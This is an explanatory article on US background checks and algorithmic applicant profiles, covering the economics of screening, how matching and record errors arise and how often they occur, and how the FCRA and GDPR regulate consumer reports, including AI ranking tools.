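# Background checks and algorithmic profiles: what applicants can see, what they can contest, and how the law regulates it

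## What applicants and firms each know

A background check is an inquiry into a person's past that an employer, landlord or lender makes before hiring, renting to or lending to them. In the United States, private companies do much of this work. They gather court records, credit histories and details of past jobs and tenancies, and sell the result as a report, a score or just a recommendation to accept or refuse the applicant. A person's profile is the set of data, inferences and scores that others use to judge them, and applicants often never see it.

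Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. Background checks involve two such asymmetries. An employer cannot tell how honest or capable an applicant is, so it orders a check. The check then produces a profile that the applicant cannot see. American and European law mostly address the second asymmetry by giving applicants rights to notice, access and correction, though they have rather different starting points.

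### One application and the parties to it

Suppose a bookkeeper applies for a job at a hospital. The hospital is the user, meaning the employer, landlord or lender that receives a report or score and acts on it. Its recruitment site may run on software from a model vendor, a company that builds the statistical model that scores or ranks candidates. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026), Daniel Cohen, a lawyer who represents consumers in background-check disputes, describes platforms that combine work history, education, online profiles and public records into a match score, a ranking or a flag. The plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit against the recruiting platform Eightfold allege that a low ranking can end an application before anyone reads it.

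The bookkeeper ranks well, so the hospital orders a report from a screening firm, a company that compiles or scores information about applicants and supplies it to others. Screening firms buy much of their material. According to Upturn's *Comments to the CFPB on data brokers*, large data brokers get court records from smaller brokers, including contractors who specialise in collecting them from local courts. Some screening firms are subsidiaries of the large brokers. A credit bureau supplies the credit history, and former employers confirm dates and job titles. The screening firm decides which of these records belong to the bookkeeper and sends the report to the hospital, where someone reads it, or just the summary, and decides whether to make an offer.

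The bookkeeper has dealt only with the hospital, although five or six organisations may have handled data about her. The user of a report does not always see the file either. Many tenant-screening tools give the landlord only a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without the reasons, according to the housing magazine Shelterforce (2025) and *Digital Denials*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an American advocacy group. These landlords could not explain a refusal even if they wanted to.

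### The main kinds of check

Criminal-record checks cover arrests, charges and convictions. Screening firms often scrape the records from online court databases or buy them from data brokers, according to NCLC's *Zombie Records*. Courts create the records for their own purposes, and matching them to applicants is error-prone.

Credit checks work differently for jobs and for homes. Employers see an applicant's accounts, available credit, payment history, bankruptcies, liens, and the work history the applicant once gave to lenders, but not the credit score, according to Vinny Parthasarathy, a Harvard law student writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor. Employers mostly order these checks for jobs that involve money or confidential data, such as bookkeeping. For tenants, the score itself matters a great deal. In the *2025 National Renter Survey*, a nationally representative study for the National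 Low Income Housing Coalition, Abdelhadi, Pish and colleagues (2026) asked renters why landlords had refused them. The most common answer was a low or missing credit score. Among refused applicants who had learned the reason, 51.0% of those who eventually moved gave this answer, as did 70.6% of those who had considered moving but stayed.

Employment verification confirms past jobs and salary. Screening firms sell it alongside checks of education and professional licences, according to *It's important to know what goes into your background screening reports* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator. It is the easiest kind of check for applicants to understand, since it mostly verifies what they have already told the employer.

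Tenant history consists largely of past rentals and eviction cases. Gold (2025), in *Asymmetrical Tenancies*, notes that the reports emphasise eviction filings and leave out important context. A filing shows only that a landlord went to court, not that the landlord won or that the tenant did anything wrong.

Scores inferred by AI are a newer product. A model produces them by comparing the applicant with other people, whereas courts, banks or former employers recorded everything described above. The CFPB's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* treats customised rental risk scores as a market problem separate from the public records and credit data that may be used to produce them. A 2024 CFPB release, now archived, describes scores that estimate how likely current workers are to quit or take part in union organising.

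Figures for the share of US employers that run checks of any kind cluster around 95%, but they are poorly sourced. Cohen gives more than 95% and Parthasarathy more than 96%, neither with a source. One figure with a clear origin comes from a survey of 2,137 human-resources professionals by the screening industry's own trade association, which Uebel (2018) reports in *National Survey Confirms Nearly Universal Adoption of Employment Background Checks*, on a screening firm's blog. The most careful official estimate covers only credit checks. *Preemployment Credit Checks* (2024), a research brief for the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), estimates that about half of employers use them, based on surveys by employer and trade associations that the brief describes as the only estimates available. It seems safe to say that most American employers run some kind of check. For rental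 housing, Urban Institute's *Opening the "Black Box" of Tenant Screening* (2025) says only that landlords "overwhelmingly" use screening reports. Housing advocates told Shelterforce that roughly 2,000 companies sell tenant-screening software, in a market worth more than $1.3 billion, though one of them added that nobody really knows how many companies there are.

### What the applicant knows and the firm does not

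The economic case for screening begins with Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which models a used-car market where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which a buyer values at 3*p*/4. This is less than *p*, so no one buys.

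Akerlof applied the argument to hiring. An employer who cannot distinguish well-qualified from badly qualified applicants may judge them by a statistic about their group. In his example, an employer without any racial prejudice might still refuse to hire anyone from a minority group in pursuit of profit. The refusal would perpetuate itself, because a member of the group who trained hard would raise the group's average but gain little personally. Credible information about the individual breaks this cycle. Akerlof had school grades in mind, but a clean record or a steady payment history could also provide such information. Each is a signal, an observable fact that helps a firm estimate a quality it cannot observe.

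Signals cost something to produce, however, and Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, showed that the cost can outweigh the benefit. In his simplest model, able workers produce θ₁ and less able workers θ₂. Workers know which they are. Firms do not, and pay everyone they cannot tell apart the average output of that group. A perfect test costs *c* per person, and the condition that matters is

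θ₁ − θ₂ > *c* > θ₁ − θ̄,

where θ̄ is the average output of all workers. Put in some numbers. Able workers produce 100, the others 60, there are equally many of each, and the test costs 30. If nobody takes the test, everyone earns 80, and an able worker who paid for it would end up with 70, so nobody bothers. But suppose the able workers do all take it. Firms now know that anyone untested is less able and pay 60, which makes the test worth buying: the able keep 70 after paying for it. Both situations are stable, and in the second everyone is poorer.

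The model is deliberately built on the harsh assumption that workers produce the same output wherever they are, so the test only redistributes money. Stiglitz went on to drop that assumption, and screening then has real benefits, chiefly because it puts people into jobs that suit them. He also showed that if workers can prove their ability at little expense, the best will do so. The average ability of the rest then falls, so the best of them gain by supplying proof too, and this continues until only the least able supply none. Employers can then infer low ability from a lack of proof, so a right to refuse a background check does little for an applicant whose rivals have all agreed to one.

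Rental applicants often pay just to be considered. Abdelhadi and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly three-quarters of renters who had moved within the previous year paid an application fee, with a median of $75.

### What the firm knows and the applicant does not

Stiglitz noticed the opposite asymmetry as well, in a passage of a few lines. Suppose a firm does research and finds out which workers are more productive than the market believes. If it keeps the finding secret, it can hire them at the average wage and pocket the difference. If the finding gets out, rival employers bid up their pay and the workers collect the gain. So the able worker wants the information public and the firm wants it private. (The less able worker may prefer that nobody have it.)

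Screening firms and model vendors now hold secret information on a large scale. They know what is in an applicant's file and how much weight a score gives to each item. They may also know what happened to thousands of earlier people with similar files, such as who paid the rent, who defaulted and who left within a year, while the applicant can generalise only from their own life.

*Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) models what a firm can do with that last kind of knowledge. Its example is insurance, the textbook case of a customer who knows more than the firm. Akerlof had argued that older people struggle to buy medical cover because they can judge their own health better than the insurer can, so each rise in premiums leaves a sicker group of buyers. In the new model, the customer still knows something the insurer doesn't, such as whether his habits are disciplined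 or indulgent. A second trait, a hidden physiological vulnerability, also raises his expected medical costs, and neither he nor the insurer can observe it. But the insurer has data on many other people and knows the correlation, ρ, between the two traits. The customer knows how common each trait is but doesn't know ρ.

Suppose half the population has indulgent habits, half has the vulnerability, and the correlation between the two is ρ. The expected loss is 20 for someone with neither, 40 for indulgent habits alone, 80 for the vulnerability alone and 100 for both. An indulgent customer has a (1 + ρ)/2 chance of being vulnerable, so his expected loss is 70 + 30ρ, while a disciplined customer's is 50 − 30ρ. If ρ is 0.6, these losses are 88 and 32. If ρ is −0.6, they are 52 and 68, and the disciplined customer is the worse risk. A customer who knows his habits but not ρ therefore cannot tell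 whether they make him a good or bad risk. The insurer knows ρ and could tell if it also knew his habits.

The insurer earns more by tailoring its contracts to the true value of ρ, because tailored contracts sort customers better. But an alert customer can infer ρ from the contracts on offer. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that the most profitable strategy conceals ρ over one range of values and reveals it everywhere else. The range depends on the value of ρ at which both types of customer expect the same loss, so that the customer's private fact gives him no advantage. In the example that value is −1/3, where both expect to lose 60. The insurer conceals just enough values for the customer's best guess of ρ to be −1/3. If every ρ between −1 and 1 is equally likely, it conceals all values below 1/3. Within that range it sells everyone full cover and keeps the entire gain from the trade.

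This all assumes that the customer reasons like a statistician. If he instead believes whatever the insurer tells him about ρ, the insurer does best by telling him roughly the reverse of the truth. It then sells a lot of expensive cover to people who are unlikely to claim and very little to people who are likely to.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also compared remedies. Competition from insurers without the data left customers better off and raised total surplus. Forcing the insurer to publish its statistics also helped customers, but lowered total surplus. They suggest that making people aware of how firms use their data may protect them better than publishing the data would, and they name the GDPR among the measures that could be assessed this way.

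The pricing results do not carry over directly to the bookkeeper. She has no menu of premiums to reason backwards from. She gets only an offer or a refusal, and a refusal tells her very little. The model also assumes that the firm's statistics are right, which is far from certain in hiring. Parthasarathy quotes public testimony by TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, that it had "no research to show any statistical correlation" between credit reports and job performance or fraud. A firm can be the only one that knows how its score works even if the score predicts poorly. But the bookkeeper is still in the same basic position as the people in the model, because she may know every fact about her own past and be unable to work out what those facts imply in somebody else's model.

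The imbalance goes further in housing. Gold points out that landlords get comprehensive histories of prospective tenants, while tenants cannot get equally detailed information about landlords. Affordable rentals are also scarce, and an applicant with few alternatives is in a weak position to press for answers.

### Four things an applicant may not know

It helps to split the applicant's ignorance into four parts, because a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

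1. That a profile exists. Workers often have no idea that anyone is collecting information about them or that employers use it, according to the CFPB release. Someone who does not suspect that there is a file will not ask for a copy.
2. What the profile contains. The same release lists this among workers' top complaints. The contents include any records that belong to somebody else, and any inferences a model has added.
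3. How the user or the model weighs the contents. A full copy of the file does not reveal whether a late payment from four years ago counts for a lot, a little or nothing.
4. Whether the profile decided the outcome. Landlords had turned down one in five of the renters who moved or considered moving over two years, and 34.2% of those refused never learned why, Abdelhadi and colleagues found.

If the hospital rejects the bookkeeper, she knows that a report exists because she signed a consent form. She can obtain a copy and find an unpaid medical bill in it, but she cannot tell whether the hospital counted the bill against her or just preferred another candidate. If the software had ranked her too low for the hospital to order a report, she might not know that there was a ranking to ask about.

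### Where the two bodies of law came from

The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 because companies were compiling detailed dossiers on consumers and selling them to lenders, insurers and employers. The people described in the dossiers had little means of finding out what they contained. According to the CFPB release, Congress was particularly conscious of how such reports could affect a person's employment, so the Act has covered jobs as well as loans from the start. Its opening section acknowledges that the banking system depends on fair and accurate credit reporting, and calls for reporting firms to be fair and impartial and to respect privacy. The Act lets firms compile and sell reports for approved purposes, but employers must get the applicant's consent, users must give notice when they refuse someone because of a report, and reporting firms must deal with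 disputes.

European data-protection law grew out of worry about records of all kinds, especially governments' computerised files. The German state of Hesse passed the first data-protection statute, also in 1970, and other European countries followed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, has two aims, set out in its first article. It is meant to protect people's fundamental rights, especially the right to the protection of personal data, and to let such data move freely between member states. It therefore starts from the person the data describe, whatever the industry or product. An organisation needs a legal ground to handle personal data. It must collect no more than its stated purpose requires, keep the data accurate, and tell people what it is doing with them. The GDPR also sets special limits on decisions that a machine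 makes without meaningful human involvement, which the American Act of 1970 does not address.

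## How errors enter a background file and who pays for them

The file on the bookkeeper begins years before she applies to the hospital, when companies copy court records in bulk. When an employer orders a report, a screening firm searches the copies. It decides which records are hers, combines entries that describe the same case, drops outdated ones and, for some products, turns the rest into a score. Each step tends to produce its own kind of error. Wrong entries mostly harm the applicant, but the employer is the firm's customer, which largely explains why the errors persist.

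### Buying court records in bulk

State police usually hold the best criminal records in the United States because they tie each entry to a set of fingerprints, but these records are hard to get. Lageson's *Technical Advances in Background Checking and the Impact on Work Opportunities* reports that New Jersey releases its official records only to the people they describe and to authorised users. The state's courts, however, let anyone search criminal cases by name for free, and private companies copy the data. Around 2019, when Lageson wrote, one website held 334,765 New Jersey records, and the biggest vendors advertised hundreds of millions from across the country.

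Lageson, a sociologist, said in The Appeal's *Background Check Industry Profits Off ‘Digital Punishment,’ Despite Flawed Data* that data brokers "go after the cheap stuff", which dates from before any conviction. The typical error at this step is therefore a missing outcome. An arrest or charge enters the database but the dismissal months later does not, so the case looks open in the report.

A case's outcome may be missing from a background file because the screening firm did not look for it or because nobody recorded it. Of the 98 New Jersey residents in Lageson's study, 15 had at least one entry on their official state record with no outcome available, and 13 had an arrest marked as pending in court, often more than ten years old. One man found a 1981 burglary arrest still listed as pending, though he had no memory of it and neither the Newark police nor the county court had any record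 of it. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Background Screening* (2024), an advisory opinion on how the FCRA applies to screening firms, cites a 2018 survey in which state databases held a final outcome for an average of 64% of arrests from the previous five years.

### Deciding whose record it is

Screening firms rarely have fingerprints, so they compare names, dates of birth, addresses and sometimes Social Security numbers. The typical error is to pick the wrong person and list a stranger's conviction as the applicant's. The crudest method is name-only matching, in which the firm attaches a record to anyone with the same or a similar name. NCLC found some firms still doing this in 2019, according to the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021).

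Matching birth dates as well as names prevents most false matches, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the bookkeeper has no criminal record, but 2,000 other people in the country share her name, 30% of them have a record, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years. (The 30% is realistic, since as many as one in three Americans have faced arrest or a criminal charge, according to The Appeal.) A search by name alone returns about 600 people, all of them wrong. Adding the year of birth reduces that to 12. Adding the full date, one of roughly 18,262 in 50 years, reduces it to an average of 0.03, so about one in 30 people in her position would still get somebody else's record.

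That is tolerable for her name but not for very common ones. The CFPB cites a study that found more than 30,000 Americans called James Smith, and a court that put the number of David Smiths above 125,000. The same assumptions give these results:

| People sharing the name | Wrong candidates, name only | Name and birth year | Name and full birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 600 | 12 | 0.03 |
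| 30,000 | 9,000 | 180 | 0.5 |
| 125,000 | 37,500 | 750 | 2 |

A David Smith with a clean record can therefore expect a search to return two strangers' records, even if the firm requires an exact match on his date of birth. Searching only the places where he has lived would reduce that number but could miss a conviction from somewhere else.

Some firms accept looser matches. Court clerks misspell names and transpose digits, so a firm that accepts only exact matches will miss records that belong to the applicant. According to a 2018 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, the tenant-screening company RealPage required an exact match only on the last name and accepted approximate matches on the first name, middle name and date of birth. If a firm searching for the bookkeeper accepted any birth date in the right month and year,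 the expected number of wrong candidates would rise from 0.03 to 1.

A loose matching rule puts more of other people's records in the report (false positives), while a strict one leaves out more of the person's own (false negatives). How strict a firm makes the rule depends on which mistake its customers mind more.

The same rule also produces more errors for some groups than for others. The CFPB cites census data showing that 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, while 319 cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. Surnames are also more concentrated among Black and Asian Americans. Because more people in these groups share each surname, more of them end up with a stranger's record in their file.

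### Merging, updating and scoring

A firm that buys records from several sources may receive the same case more than once. If it doesn't notice, the report lists one conviction as two. The stages of a single case, such as an arrest and the conviction that followed, can also look like separate events.

*Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a July 2026 lawsuit by a woman in North Carolina who had a job offer from a health and rehabilitation facility when the screening company HR-Revolution sent in its report. According to her complaint, the report listed two of her cases twice each, failed to show properly that some charges had been dismissed, and left out the early end of her probation. She learned the same day, in front of her orientation class, that she had to leave. No court has ruled on any of this. The FTC made similar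 allegations about duplicates against the screening firms HireRight, AppFolio and TransUnion Rental Screening Solutions, the last jointly with the CFPB.

Copies of court records also go out of date. Sealing a record hides it from public view and expunging it removes it altogether, but neither changes the copies that companies have already bought. A screening firm that searches an old copy will still report the case. The remedy is fairly simple. Pennsylvania's court administration regularly sends its bulk subscribers a list of expunged cases, and its contracts require them to delete those cases. A firm can also check its copy against the court's current data before it sends a report. Even then, a deleted record can return if another vendor supplies it again.

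The FCRA bars most unfavourable information older than seven years from background reports, with exceptions for criminal convictions and certain large transactions. The CFPB found firms counting the seven years for a dismissed charge from the date of the dismissal, when they should have counted from the date of the charge. A charge from March 2017 that was dismissed in March 2020 should have disappeared from reports in March 2024, but counting from the dismissal keeps it there until March 2027.

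Scoring or grading a record requires someone to decide how serious it is, but the data often omit this. *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, a 2025 study in *PLOS ONE*, used checks an employer had bought from a private service. The checks gave no offence dates. They often did not show whether an offence was a felony or a less serious misdemeanour, so the researchers had to work out the severity by hand from free-text descriptions.

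Screening firms also misreport how serious a conviction is. The Appeal describes the case of Tony Taylor, who carried his licensed handgun into Minneapolis City Hall without knowing that the building contained a courthouse. He pleaded guilty on terms that would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour after three years of probation, which he completed. The screening firm Inflection Risk Solutions later reported him as a violent felon, and Airbnb banned him for life. The firm listed two violent felonies for his wife, who was convicted of the same charge.

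A credit score can also be wrong when the file behind it is right. According to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*, a three-week coding error in 2022 led Equifax, one of the big three credit bureaus, to misreport people's scores to lenders. Equifax agreed to pay those people $100 million. An applicant might not discover such an error even by checking every line of her credit file.

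### How often the reports are wrong

The most detailed evidence on criminal-record checks comes from *The Problem with Criminal Records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024). Lageson and Stewart studied 101 people in New Jersey with at least one past criminal charge and obtained three records for each: the official state record, a report from an FCRA-regulated consumer reporting agency, and one from an unregulated people-search service. They used the state record as the standard and reviewed it with participants in interviews. The table combines their published results with counts of individual charges from Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives and Costing Billions*.

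| | Regulated check | People-search service |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with at least one false positive | 60% | 50% |
| Participants with at least one false negative | 90% | 92% |
| Official charges missed, out of 1,323 | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
| Reported charges absent from the state record | 472 | 715 |
| Those charges as a share of all charges reported | 42% | 74% |

The last row matters most to an employer reading a report. The regulated firm found 651 of the official charges and added 472 others, so roughly two in five of the charges it reported were not on the state record. The 74% figure in the CFPB's 2024 opinion appears to be the result for the people-search service. The regulated firm's reports, the kind employers are supposed to buy, were more accurate than that but still poor.

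Some individual cases are extreme. One study participant's state record showed two drug convictions, from 1986 and 1991, but his regulated report added 78 charges, including armed robbery, burglary and arson. In Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don’t Always Check Out*, Stewart explains that the man in what seems to be the same case had once used an alias similar to one used by another man with a very long record. A second participant lost his job of almost 30 years when his employer began checking its existing staff. He found another job and lost that too, over an assault committed in another state by a man who shared his name, his birthday and three of the last four digits of his Social Security number.

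Accurso also describes a woman whom police arrested in 2010 after she tried to fill a forged prescription and had a minor car accident with an officer. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder. A judge dismissed that charge, but her regulated report still listed two counts of attempted murder.

Legal aid organisations referred the participants, so the sample leaves out people without a record, who make up most applicants. The study therefore does not show how likely an applicant with no record is to be given somebody else's conviction, which is the important number for the bookkeeper. People who seek legal help may also have unusually long or tangled records. These participants averaged 13 official charges each, and a firm that missed only 5% of charges at random would still omit at least one charge for about half of the people with records that long. The percentages of people affected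 may therefore make the matching look worse than it is. But the regulated firm missed 51% of all charges, which long records do not explain.

The state record isn't a perfect standard either. Another man in Lageson's earlier study had municipal violations that never reached his state file because nobody had taken his fingerprints. If a commercial report had included them, they would have counted as false positives when checked against the state file. Fingerprints prevent mistaken identity, but they don't supply a missing case outcome. The Appeal cites two reports that found that between 50% and 80% of FBI records were at least partly inaccurate or incomplete.

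In *Multi-level Analyses of Accuracy and Error in Digital Criminal Record Data*, Lageson (2022) traced the records of 178 people in Minnesota and New Jersey through court websites, four commercial background checks and two mugshot galleries. Their official files contained 4,874 events. Another 3,368 appeared only in outside sources, probably because companies had mismatched or misunderstood data bought in bulk.

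An older but more representative study covers credit reports. In that study, which the FTC reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people selected to resemble the general public reviewed 2,968 of their credit reports with a trained helper. One in four participants found an error that might affect a credit score, and one in five disputed an error and got at least one bureau to correct it. About one in 20 had a score change by more than 25 points after a correction, and one in 250 by more than 100. In an FTC follow-up, most people with unresolved disputes still believed their reports were wrong.

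The credit industry draws a more favourable conclusion from the same study. Its trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), emphasises that "just" 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for products such as car loans and insurance. It also cites a 2011 study by the research group PERC, which it calls the most comprehensive independent review of credit-report accuracy. The 5% figure is reasonable for lending, since an error such as a misspelt street name doesn't stop anyone getting a loan. It is less useful for hiring, because employers don't see the score and could still be put off by an entry that barely moves it. The figure doesn't cover criminal records, which are harder to match to the right person.

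Credit reports have also changed since 2012. After a settlement with more than 30 state attorneys general, the three big bureaus began in July 2017 to require a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth for any public record. They also had to refresh the data at least every 90 days. By April 2018, according to the CFPB, they had stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens, which left bankruptcies as the only public records. Other reporting firms continued to include judgments and liens. Stricter matching was clearly possible, but it meant leaving out many records.

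### Why the errors persist

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the screening firm finds a conviction that has a 10% chance of being the bookkeeper's. If it is hers and the hospital hires her without knowing about it, the hospital loses $20,000 on average. If it is someone else's and the hospital rejects her, the hospital loses $500 in extra recruiting and she loses $10,000 in pay. The hospital therefore loses less on average by rejecting her ($450) than by hiring her ($2,000), even though the conviction is probably someone else's.

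The match has a 10% chance of being correct, so ignoring it costs the hospital $2,000 on average (10% of $20,000). Rejecting the applicant costs the hospital $450 on average (90% of $500), so it rejects her. But a mistaken rejection also costs her $10,000, which raises their combined average cost to $9,450 (90% of $10,500). Rejecting her therefore saves the hospital $1,550 but leaves the two of them together $7,450 worse off than if it had ignored the match.

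More generally, let *p* be the chance that the match is right, *M* the cost to the employer of missing a real record and *W* its cost of a wrongful rejection. Acting on the match is cheaper for the employer whenever

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

With these figures, an employer wants to hear about any match with more than a 2.4% chance of being right. If *W* included the applicant's $10,000, that threshold would be 34%. A screening firm that withheld every match below 34% would be serving applicants at the expense of its customers. Michelle Drake, one of Taylor's lawyers, sues such firms for a living, but the arithmetic supports what she told The Appeal, that the profit motive leads them to "over-report" and "over-label".

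The assumption that a missed record is expensive has some basis. An employer that hires a dangerous person without checking can face a negligent-hiring claim, and Accurso puts the average settlement at more than $1 million. A 2% chance of a settlement that size would account for the whole $20,000. A Boston company hired a home healthcare worker without a check that would have revealed six felonies, including the abuse of an elderly client. The worker murdered a disabled man and the man's grandmother, and the estate won $26.5 million.

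The $9,450 leaves out the gain to whoever gets the job instead of the bookkeeper. Where many people compete for few jobs, that gain may offset much of her loss. But the same false match can reappear when later employers check her background, as it did for the man who lost two jobs.

In the example, knowing for certain whose conviction it was would save the hospital the $450 cost of acting on a doubtful match, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for a proper look at the court file. But some background checks sell for only about $25, which doesn't buy much work at a courthouse. And if the report presents the match as fact, the hospital has no reason to think a closer look is needed. The screening firm knows how weak the match is and its customer does not, which is the same information asymmetry the applicant faces. Missed records are even harder for an employer to notice, since an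 employee with an unreported conviction usually looks just like one without.

Legal liability could change the calculation. If each false match cost the hospital an additional *L*, acting on the match would cost 90% of ($500 + *L*), which exceeds $2,000 when *L* is above about $1,722. Making the screening firm liable would have a similar effect if the firm withheld weak matches or charged more for them. But most people who lose a job over an error never sue. If one in ten recovers anything, the average award has to be above $17,000 to have the same effect.

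Actual payments can be far smaller. The class action that Taylor joined against Inflection Risk Solutions settled for $4 million, or about $100 for each of nearly 40,000 people. Many of them may have lost little or nothing, so the $100 does not measure what a lost job is worth, but it does suggest how little errors can cost the firm that makes them.

### What the FCRA requires of the firms

Section 607(b) of the FCRA requires a consumer reporting agency to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person in the report. The duty concerns procedures, even though "maximum possible" sounds absolute. An agency that takes reasonable care and still sends out a wrong report has not broken this section, so the applicant bears the harm from errors that reasonable care would not have prevented.

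Much therefore depends on what counts as reasonable. In *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010), a federal appeals court held that comparing only names was not enough when TransUnion flagged a consumer as a possible match for a government sanctions list. TransUnion's own files had shown that the alert concerned someone else. Another appeals court took the same view of the company's matching in *Ramirez v. TransUnion* (2020), but the Supreme Court later overturned that decision on other grounds. In a 2021 opinion, the CFPB applied the principle to every consumer reporting agency and warned that even matching a name plus one other identifier might not be enough. In a 2024 opinion, it added that firms need procedures to catch duplicates, find available case outcomes and keep sealed or expunged records out.

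The CFPB withdrew both opinions in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency explained that it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Section 607(b) and the court rulings have not changed, but firms no longer have an official list of what they must do, and the CFPB has said it will not prioritize enforcing that list.

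Section 613 adds a duty for employment reports that has no equivalent for reports on tenants or borrowers. It applies when a firm reports public records, such as arrests or convictions, that are likely to hurt the applicant's chances of getting the job. The firm must either notify the applicant, when it sends the report, that it is passing on public records and to whom, or maintain strict procedures to ensure that the records are complete and up to date, meaning that the report shows their current status.

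A firm can send a notice instead of meeting the stricter standard, but the notice may come too late to help. According to Romero, the woman suing HR-Revolution alleges that the company never told her it was sending public records to her employer, which left her no chance to correct them. By her own account, she lost the job on the day the report arrived, so a notice sent that day would have given her a few hours at most. A properly updated record would have shown the dismissals from the start.

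European law focuses more on preventing private files of this kind. The GDPR requires landlords and employers, as well as screening firms, to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Under Article 10, only official authorities may handle criminal-conviction data, except in cases that the law specifically authorises, and only an official authority may control a comprehensive register of convictions. In many EU countries, according to The Appeal, only law enforcement can consult criminal records directly, and the person concerned decides whether to share them with anyone else. Employers there may still get an incomplete record, but they are much less likely to get one that belongs to someone else.

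## Deciding whether a profile is covered by law

The FCRA's duties apply only if the information about the bookkeeper is a consumer report and the company that supplied it is a consumer reporting agency. Otherwise, the Act gives her no say over the check and no right to a notice, a copy or a correction. The hospital judged her using a screening firm's report and a ranking from recruitment software. The firm and its report clearly meet the definitions, but the ranking may not be a consumer report, and its supplier may not be a consumer reporting agency. A federal judge in California heard arguments about a very similar product in August 2026.

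Europe's GDPR applies to almost any data about an identifiable person, so disputes under it are mostly about whether a machine made the decision. Colorado and California have written similar tests, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The definitions in the FCRA

Section 603(d) of the Act defines a consumer report, and section 603(f) defines the agency that produces one. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers and software companies, reduces these definitions to three questions about the supplier, the report and its use. Splitting the questions a little further makes hard cases easier to follow.

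1. Who compiles the information. The company must regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative. Either activity is enough, so a firm that only scores data gathered by others can qualify.
2. For whom. It must do this in order to supply consumer reports to third parties. A company that studies applicants purely for its own use supplies nobody.
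3. About what. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. One of the seven will do.
4. For what use. Someone must use the information, expect to use it or have collected it at least partly to judge whether a person is eligible for consumer credit, insurance, employment or another purpose the Act lists. Renting a home falls under the last of these. Employment includes promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring.
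5. Whether the exclusion applies. A report does not count if it contains information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report.

The list of seven subjects extends beyond credit data because companies in the 1960s were also selling information about people's private lives. The plaintiffs' filing in the California case, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, cites a speech by Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill. He described a company with dossiers on 45 million people that covered their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, based mostly on what neighbours said.

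The exclusion is narrower than it may look. Suppose the bookkeeper's former employer tells the hospital that she worked there for four years and was often late. That is the employer's own experience of her, so the call is not a consumer report. If the employer adds that her previous boss had also found her unpunctual, the information no longer comes solely from its own dealings with her. (A one-off phone call would still not make the employer an agency, because agencies do this regularly and for money.)

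The two definitions are also circular, because a consumer report comes from a consumer reporting agency, which is defined as a firm that supplies consumer reports. In practice, lawyers on both sides therefore argue about why a company gathered the information and what it expected its customers to do with it.

### A purchased check, an in-house model and a people-search site

The criminal-record check the hospital buys meets every part of the definition. The screening firm regularly assembles court records and sells them to employers. A conviction bears on character and reputation, and the hospital uses it to decide whether to hire. The firm has had no dealings with the bookkeeper, so it cannot claim to be reporting its own experience. A report counts in any format, even if it is spoken.

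Now suppose the hospital builds its own model, trains it on the careers of its past employees, and runs each new CV through it. No third party supplies a report, so the FCRA does not apply to the score. The Act also would not apply if the hospital's own staff searched a court website for the applicant's name and mistook a stranger's conviction for hers. She could lose the job because of that mistake, but she would have none of the Act's rights against the hospital. If the hospital also buys her credit history and feeds it into the model, the model's output is still not covered, but the credit history is a consumer report. A refusal based even partly on that history triggers the Act's notice duties.

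It is harder to tell whether the FCRA covers people-search sites. They sell reports on named individuals to anyone who pays, but their terms typically forbid customers to use the reports for hiring, renting or lending. The sites argue that they do not expect any use that the FCRA covers. But the definition covers information "used or expected to be used" for employment. If a recruiter at the hospital ignores the terms and buys a report on the bookkeeper, the recruiter's actual use might be enough to meet that definition, taken literally.

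In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends its information to serve as a consumer report. The plaintiff had lost a job opportunity after a state agency checked him on a Thomson Reuters database that wrongly showed a theft conviction. The court decided that Thomson Reuters was not a consumer reporting agency because it had made its customers promise not to use the database in that way and had taken steps to enforce the promise.

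A federal court in Minnesota reached the opposite result in *Finlay v. MyLife* (2021), refusing to dismiss a claim that MyLife was a consumer reporting agency. MyLife ran a people-search site that sold background reports with a reputation score, and it too disclaimed any use that the FCRA regulates. This is a broad reading, though the court decided only that the allegations were enough for the case to go on. The FTC had taken a similar position in 2013 guidance for businesses, cited in the Kistler complaint, which warned in its title that just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough.

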